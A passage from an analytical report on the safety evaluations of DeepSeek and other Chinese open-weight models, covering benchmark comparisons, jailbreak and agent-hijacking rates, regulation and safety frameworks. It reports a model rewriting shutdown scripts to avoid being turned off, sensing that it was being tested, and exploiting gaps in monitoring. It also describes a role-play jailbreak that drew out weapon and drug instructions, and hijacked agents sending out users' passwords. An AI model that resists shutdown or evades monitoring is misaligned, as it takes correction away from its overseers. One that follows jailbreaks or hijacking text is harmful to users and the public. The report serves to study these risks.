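Some developers of open models were furious. Eric Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the evaluation a political "hit piece" meant to protect American companies. Hartford makes Dolphin, a family of models without the usual refusals, and clearly doesn't consider a model's willingness to answer much of a fault, but some of his objections still deserve an answer.

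He complained that CAISI hadn't compared DeepSeek with other open models such as Llama and Mistral. This is only partly true, because gpt-oss is an open-weight model. Its capability scores appear beside DeepSeek's in a table that CAISI published that December:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
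| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

V3.1 trails GPT-5 on all eight benchmarks, but it beats gpt-oss on six of them and loses only on the cyber ones. Lutnick's phrase "DeepSeek trailing far behind" fairly describes the cyber results against GPT-5, America's best closed model, but it is wrong about gpt-oss, the American open model.

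The security comparison would matter most for Hartford's case, but NIST's summary gives a single 8% figure for the American models and doesn't separate gpt-oss from the rest. Hartford called gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but offered no test. Cisco later tested four versions of gpt-oss and found that the large standard model was the most resistant and that the main weakness was attacks spread over several turns of conversation. That result ranks the model only against other versions of gpt-oss. Hartford's case has better support for Llama, given how it did in Cisco's first test, and CAISI's 2025 comparison would have been more informative if it had included a Meta model.

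He objects to private benchmarks because outsiders can't reproduce the results. That is a real drawback, but a public benchmark's questions can end up in a model's training data. The capability gap also appears on public benchmarks. GPT-5 led V3.1 by 8 points on SWE-Bench Verified and by 33 on Cybench.

Hartford also accused NIST of conflating DeepSeek's app, which sends users' questions to China, with local copies of the weights, which send nothing. He is right about the difference, and politicians often ignored it. The House Select Committee on the CCP, for instance, accused DeepSeek of funnelling Americans' data to China, a charge that applied to the company's service but not to downloaded weights. Hartford is also right that NIST reported no backdoors or spyware, though NIST didn't claim any in its summary of the findings.

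But the behaviour CAISI measured comes with the weights, so a copy of R1-0528 that answers malicious requests will do so on any machine. Agent hijacking also weakens Hartford's advice to monitor the network to confirm that no data leaves. A model can't send anything by itself, but an agent that uses it to read and write email can, and a hijacked agent may send the user's passwords to a stranger.

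### Bare weights against filtered services

A better objection, which Hartford only touched on, is that downloaded weights come without the filters that companies run on their own services. If testers compare bare weights with a filtered American service, part of the difference they measure comes from the filters.

According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it downloaded the Chinese models from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers without extra filters. It accessed the American models through their companies' services. When testing ability, it used versions with the filters off so that refusals wouldn't lower the scores. When testing security and safeguards, it left the filters on, as they are for ordinary customers. CAISI noted that Chinese companies' own services might give different results, especially on safety.

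Less is public about the 2025 tests. Ticong writes that CAISI ran the weights of all the models locally. That fits DeepSeek's models but can't be right for GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights OpenAI and Anthropic have never released. It isn't clear from NIST's summary whether the American models' filters were on, so filters may explain some of the gap between 94% and 8%, though probably not most of it. Ticong gives a range of 5 to 12% for the American models' compliance with public jailbreaks, and if gpt-oss was among them, a model that anyone can run without filters also refused nearly all the requests.

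Whether the comparison is fair depends on what it is used for. A business choosing between a hosted American model and its own copy of DeepSeek would face the difference CAISI measured in 2026, unless it added filters. Someone who wants to know which company trained its model more carefully would need to test both models without filters. Even that test overstates how well open models would resist a determined criminal, because anyone with the weights can remove the trained refusals. For this reason, CAISI called its 2026 results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models.

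### The later evaluations and the measured lag

CAISI later tested other Chinese companies' models. In December 2025 it reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI had released a month earlier. The model was the most capable from China so far, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. When CAISI asked it politically sensitive questions, its answers matched about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, similar to R1-0528, but 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic, so an English-speaking developer could easily miss the censorship. These percentages aren't comparable with the ones from September because CAISI had enlarged the set of questions.

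In May 2026, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI used the tasks each model solved to estimate every model's ability and every task's difficulty, assuming that the chance of success depends on the difference between the two. The lag is the time since American models first reached DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated ability.

V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This gap means that if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed close to the level of GPT-5, released in August 2025.

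DeepSeek's own figures suggested a smaller gap. On the benchmarks it chose to report, V4 Pro was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI had fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, and it found the widest gap on tests that developers can't easily prepare for. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On graduate-level science questions, which have been public for years, the scores were 90% and 96%. That pattern is the best answer to Hartford's complaint about private benchmarks, but it also means that "eight months" is an average of very different gaps. CAISI weighted five fields equally, and different weights would give a different lag.

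DeepSeek had reversed the 2025 result on cost. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. These figures use the two companies' per-token prices, so they don't measure what a business would pay to run the weights on its own machines.

The safety results changed more with GLM-5.2, which Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released on June 16, 2026. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. All 31 publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried failed. When an automated system tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. It also refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking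 requests, with or without a public jailbreak.

All of the Chinese models in these tests ran without filters, so GLM-5.2's better results must come from the model itself. An open-weight Chinese model can therefore be harder to hijack than DeepSeek's models were in 2025.

Its refusals had large gaps, however. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones, which were tested with their filters on. It also refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break into a system) without any openly criminal purpose. Security professionals do the same work for defence, which makes it hard to train a model to refuse only attackers.

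Refusals matter more as the models become better at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) describes a joint test by the British and American government institutes. In a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so a real company should be harder to break into. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

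Three weeks later, on August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). NIST lists GLM-5.3 among the models the centre has since examined. Z.ai could use the delay to improve the model's refusals, but it could not stop people who downloaded the weights from removing those refusals.

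## DeepSeek's own safety report and Chinese safety practice

On September 17, 2025, two weeks before CAISI's evaluation appeared, DeepSeek published its own safety tests of R1 in the supplement to the version of *DeepSeek-R1* in the journal Nature. The company's figures agree with Cisco's and CAISI's on the main point, that R1 without filters gave unsafe answers to most jailbreak prompts.

### R1 with and without its filter

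DeepSeek calls the filter on its own service a "risk control system". After each exchange, a program compares the user's question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and R1's answer to V3 with a prompt that sets out eleven safety standards. V3 checks whether the answer breaks any of them, and if so, the system can retract it. The standards include rules on weapons, drugs, hacking, discrimination and bad medical advice, and a requirement that answers comply with local laws and policies.

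On six public safety benchmarks, R1 with the filter averaged 95.0%, slightly above Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (94.6%) and OpenAI's o1 (93.6%). Without the filter, it averaged 85.9%, the lowest of the models compared. DeepSeek gave separate unfiltered scores only for HarmBench, the set of harmful tasks Cisco had drawn on, so the whole drop comes from that benchmark. R1 scored 89.3% on it with the filter and 35.0% without.

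DeepSeek attributed R1's poor HarmBench result to copyright questions, such as a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". But copyright tasks make up only a quarter of HarmBench's 400 tasks, so they can explain at most 25 of the 65 percentage points R1 lost. When R1's reasoning was hidden, its score rose from 35% to 58%, which suggests that about a third of the failures were only in the reasoning.

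DeepSeek also wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek randomly combined these questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates.

| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, jailbreaks | Refusals, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
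| R1 without filter | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 without filter | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |

DeepSeek concluded that R1's own safety was moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and that the filter raised it to a "superior" standard. In the detailed results, it called both GPT-4o and unfiltered R1 "relatively unsafe". The comparison with GPT-4o holds for plain questions but not for jailbreaks, where R1's rate of unsafe answers was almost three times as high. DeepSeek also wrote that R1 did exceptionally well on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour, which was true only with the filter on. Without it, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of those questions, the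 worst result of any model in the test.

DeepSeek advised developers who offer R1 as a service to add a similar filter, and it published its review prompt in full. It blamed the weakness of open models under jailbreaks on the lack of such filters in local copies, but this can't be the whole explanation. Qwen2.5, which DeepSeek also described as unfiltered, did about as well as GPT-4o. Unfiltered V3 did much better than R1. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 from the same base model, so the difference probably comes from the separate training each received afterwards.

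R1 held up better across languages. On 9,330 questions in 50 languages, it scored 74.2% without the filter and 85.9% with it, compared with 88.3% for Claude. No language fell below DeepSeek's threshold for high risk.

DeepSeek acknowledged that a model's better reasoning can make the dangerous plans it writes, such as one for manufacturing explosives, easier to carry out. But its tests, like Cisco's, only counted unsafe answers. DeepSeek reported no tests of whether R1 could help a novice make a biological weapon, break into a network by itself or deceive the people overseeing it. It also did not test a version of R1 with weights retrained to remove its refusals.

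Digitimes cited a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of frontier risks, the most severe harms that advanced models might cause. What the evaluation covered has not been made public. Experts quoted in the article thought Beijing's wariness about AI risks led companies to keep such results quiet to avoid damaging market confidence. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* complained that without published evaluations from DeepSeek and Alibaba, the public can only take the companies at their word.

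### What Chinese testers found

Chinese researchers had been testing R1 since the month after its release. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) at China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, cited Cisco's result in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* and set out to fill the gap in Chinese-language testing. On multiple-choice questions about recognising harmful content, R1 got 71.4% right, V3 84.2% and the best model, an older Qwen, 91.1%. R1 scored lowest on discrimination, at 50.2%.

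R1 refused 67.6% of risky questions, more than V3 (59.8%) but fewer than the best Qwen model (77.7%). The researchers classed none of R1's answers as harmful, which seems inconsistent with an example they printed, in which R1 suggested ways to bring about age discrimination. Cisco's 100% failure rate for R1 came from jailbreaks, which this test didn't use, so the two results don't conflict.

The benchmark also includes political questions. One is whether posting evidence that a disputed reef belongs to the Philippines amounts to inciting secession, and the answer scored as correct is yes. A high score therefore partly reflects agreement with the Chinese government, and CAISI counted such agreement against DeepSeek's models.

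China Unicom then retrained R1 and its smaller distilled versions and released the new models. According to *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), the retrained models were much safer than the originals and reasoned about as well. Open weights allow outside developers to improve a model's safety as well as remove its safeguards.

*Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng et al., March 2025) reports a larger test, with 3,100 cases in Chinese and English, by researchers from Beihang University, the security company 360 and other institutions. On average across four kinds of harm, R1 gave unsafe answers to about 22% of plain requests in Chinese and 62% in English. V3's rates were about 9% and 13%. Both models were less safe in English, but the gap between languages was much larger for R1 than for V3. R1's gap was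 also much larger than DeepSeek's own test would suggest.

They suspected that R1's visible reasoning gives attackers more to exploit. QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model, also did badly, giving unsafe answers to 26.6% of plain requests in Chinese, compared with 3.6% for Alibaba's ordinary Qwen-Max. The jailbreak results fit the explanation less well, because V3's attack success rate reached 95 to 100% in many categories, while R1's was typically 80 to 95%. DeepSeek had found R1 far worse than V3 under jailbreaks, so the ranking evidently depends a lot on which jailbreaks the testers choose. Jailbreaks succeeded only 1.9% of the time against Hunyuan, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, so Chinese companies could avoid R1's problems.

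### What Chinese companies must do and what they have promised

Since August 2023, a company offering a chatbot to the public in mainland China has had to assess the chatbot's safety and register it with the authorities. The introduction to *Chinese AI*, an autumn 2025 Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Brian Tse of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, described these tests as stronger than any American legal requirement but roughly on par with what the leading American companies already did.

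Both Chinese research teams built their test questions from a government standard that lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in services where accuracy matters most. The standard mostly concerns what a chatbot tells the public, and none of the 31 risks is about biological weapons or losing control of an AI system.

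Registration also applies to services, not to weights. Researchers from DeepSeek and Alibaba said that the process is opaque and that exemptions for open-source AI could be risky if nobody monitors them, according to CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China's Growing AI Oversight* (2025). Chinese law is therefore weakest on downloaded copies, the form in which R1 did worst.

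On December 24, 2024, a month before R1 came out, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies also signed the voluntary AI Safety Commitments, drawn up by an industry alliance. They promised to fund safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about risks and support research on frontier safety. Concordia AI called this the strongest collective position Chinese industry had taken on AI safety. The commitments carry no penalties, though CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, asked signatories to report on what they had done by March 15, 2025.

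Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw an opportunity in the Chinese pledge. His *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) compared it with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which mostly Western companies had signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Some of the wording was identical, and Singer thought the Seoul text had inspired the Chinese one. He considered the ministry's backing significant because an earlier pledge from the same alliance had laid the groundwork for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

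Singer also found that the Chinese commitments have no red lines, a big difference from the Seoul commitments, which are built around them. A red line is a level of danger that a company promises not to cross, and the Seoul commitments also cover the steps it will take if a model gets there. The Chinese commitments do include a provision on safety measures for open-source projects, but a promise to test a model is much easier to keep than a promise to withhold it.

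He hoped more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul text at the Paris summit in February 2025 and publish their own safety frameworks. According to Concordia AI, the summit failed to produce concrete safety protocols. A November 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Governance*, listed a framework for each of five Western companies but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

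The Chinese government's guidance moved faster than the companies did. On September 15, 2025, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, released its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the new version classifies risks more finely than the 2024 edition and adds principles for grading them. TC260 used the framework to warn about the risks of open-sourced models. The framework is advisory and doesn't bind DeepSeek, though TC260 also writes the standards that regulators use. A third edition followed in September 2026.

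### Does China take AI safety seriously?

In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Brian Tse disputed an argument he often heard in Washington, that the United States needn't bother with AI safety because China doesn't. He cited mandatory testing of consumer products, national standards that mention loss of control, and the leadership's treatment of AI safety as a national security issue. In February 2025, for example, Xi Jinping discussed AI safety at a Politburo session on public security, and the revised national emergency plan listed it alongside animal epidemics. Concordia AI has also counted about 31 Chinese research groups that have published several papers on AI safety.

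Some of this evidence depends on what "safety" means. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and it can cover anything from a faulty product to a threat to Party rule. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argued that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally; the disputed reef is a small example.

Alex Colville, a researcher at the same organisation, made a more practical objection in late 2025. The China Media Project reported that in English-language tests, Colville easily got R1 to give accurate instructions for fentanyl, anthrax and several explosives. Qwen3-Max gave detailed recipes too. The tests used an old trick of asking the model to play a grandmother telling a bedtime story. OpenAI had closed that loophole long before, and it terminated the testers' accounts after a single such prompt. Colville asked why, on such a basic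 problem, a country so fixated on regulating AI was behind one with little or no regulation.

Colville used DeepSeek's own website, where the risk control system was presumably running. Colville's success is compatible with the 4.3% in DeepSeek's report. If each attempt independently has a 4.3% chance of success, someone who tries 20 different jailbreaks has a 58% chance that at least one works. Colville needed about five minutes, while some models tested by the British government's AI Security Institute took up to seven hours to break.

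Colville concluded that Beijing's priority is China's standing in the world, and that it will put this ahead of safety whenever the two conflict. Colville's main evidence was a target of 70% AI adoption across the economy and society within two years, and official commentary on a new safety framework, which mentioned winning international trust so that Chinese AI could expand abroad. Colville also thought China could not retreat from open models because Xi had promised the world more open-source cooperation.

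Tse's side can answer part of this. The mandatory tests mainly cover content the government doesn't want chatbots to produce, so poor resistance to jailbreaks is more a gap in the rules than proof that companies ignored them. A few successful prompts also can't show whether Chinese models are getting safer, because that takes repeated measurements. But heavy regulation still had not produced a model that refused to explain how to grow anthrax, which was Colville's central point.

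### What the monitoring showed by 2026

By then, Chinese institutions had begun testing for the dangers missing from DeepSeek's report. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which covered seven areas, including biological and chemical risks, hacking, deception and self-replication. It sorted models into green, yellow and red zones. No model reached red in any area, and none reached yellow for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models reached yellow for deception or self-replication.

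The lab's February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, used more complex hacking scenarios and looked at how agents can go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools. It also tested defences against these risks.

Concordia AI runs a separate monitoring platform that combines scores for each model's dangerous abilities and safeguards into a risk index. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that the highest index recorded rose over a year by 31% for hacking, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low, while those for the DeepSeek and Qwen families rose sharply and then declined in some areas. These results give Tse's side some support and also confirm that Colville was right about the gap with American models.

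Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that, by May 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. In August, Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of its platform in July, so a change in method may explain some of the increase.

The same split appears in DeepSeek's own models. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covered the August 2026 version of V4 Pro. DeepSeek paid for the evaluation, but the fee didn't depend on the outcome and the company had no say in the findings. Concordia AI found the model substantially safer than the April version. It could help users find and exploit software flaws, but it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

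Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's answers still cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails raised its robustness to attacks by 18 to 47 points, so nearly two years after R1, a DeepSeek model's safety still depended heavily on its filter.

V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia AI advised caution about this result because the model often showed signs of detecting that it was being tested. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported similar problems in October, including a tendency to exploit gaps in monitoring.

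### DeepSeek's framework

On December 3, 2026, almost two years after signing the AI Safety Commitments, DeepSeek published a frontier safety framework. The 12-page document summarises the company's policy on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the framework refers to red lines published by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, so DeepSeek has now taken up the idea of red lines, which Singer found missing in 2024.

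DeepSeek will decide separately whether to offer a model on its own service and whether to release the weights. It will test any model it plans to release openly without the service's guardrails, which is how R1 did so badly. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes three tiers, which DeepSeek assigns separately for each risk:

| Tier | The model's ability in that area | Condition for releasing the weights |
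|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | It passes the applicable safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the best closed ones | Further analysis against the red lines, strict safeguards and committee approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the best models of any kind | Evidence of a sufficient margin below the red lines, and committee approval |

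The committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy and product teams, among others, and can invite outside experts. Liu doubted that companies would strictly enforce rules they had written for themselves once safety conflicted with profit.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, recommends that developers set lower warning levels for dangerous abilities when they plan to publish a model's weights. This is because developers can't take back published weights, and even harmless retraining can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. The framework leaves out loss of control because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

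DeepSeek's L3 rule follows similar logic, but its tiers are relative to what other companies have already released. DeepSeek presumably reasons that a weaker model adds little danger once a stronger one is available to everyone. The drawback is that if a competitor publishes the weights of a more dangerous model, DeepSeek's next model can drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. Concordia AI found V4 Pro 0813 less capable than the best open-weight models in every area it tested, so under the new policy the model would probably have been L1, and DeepSeek could have released it without asking the committee.
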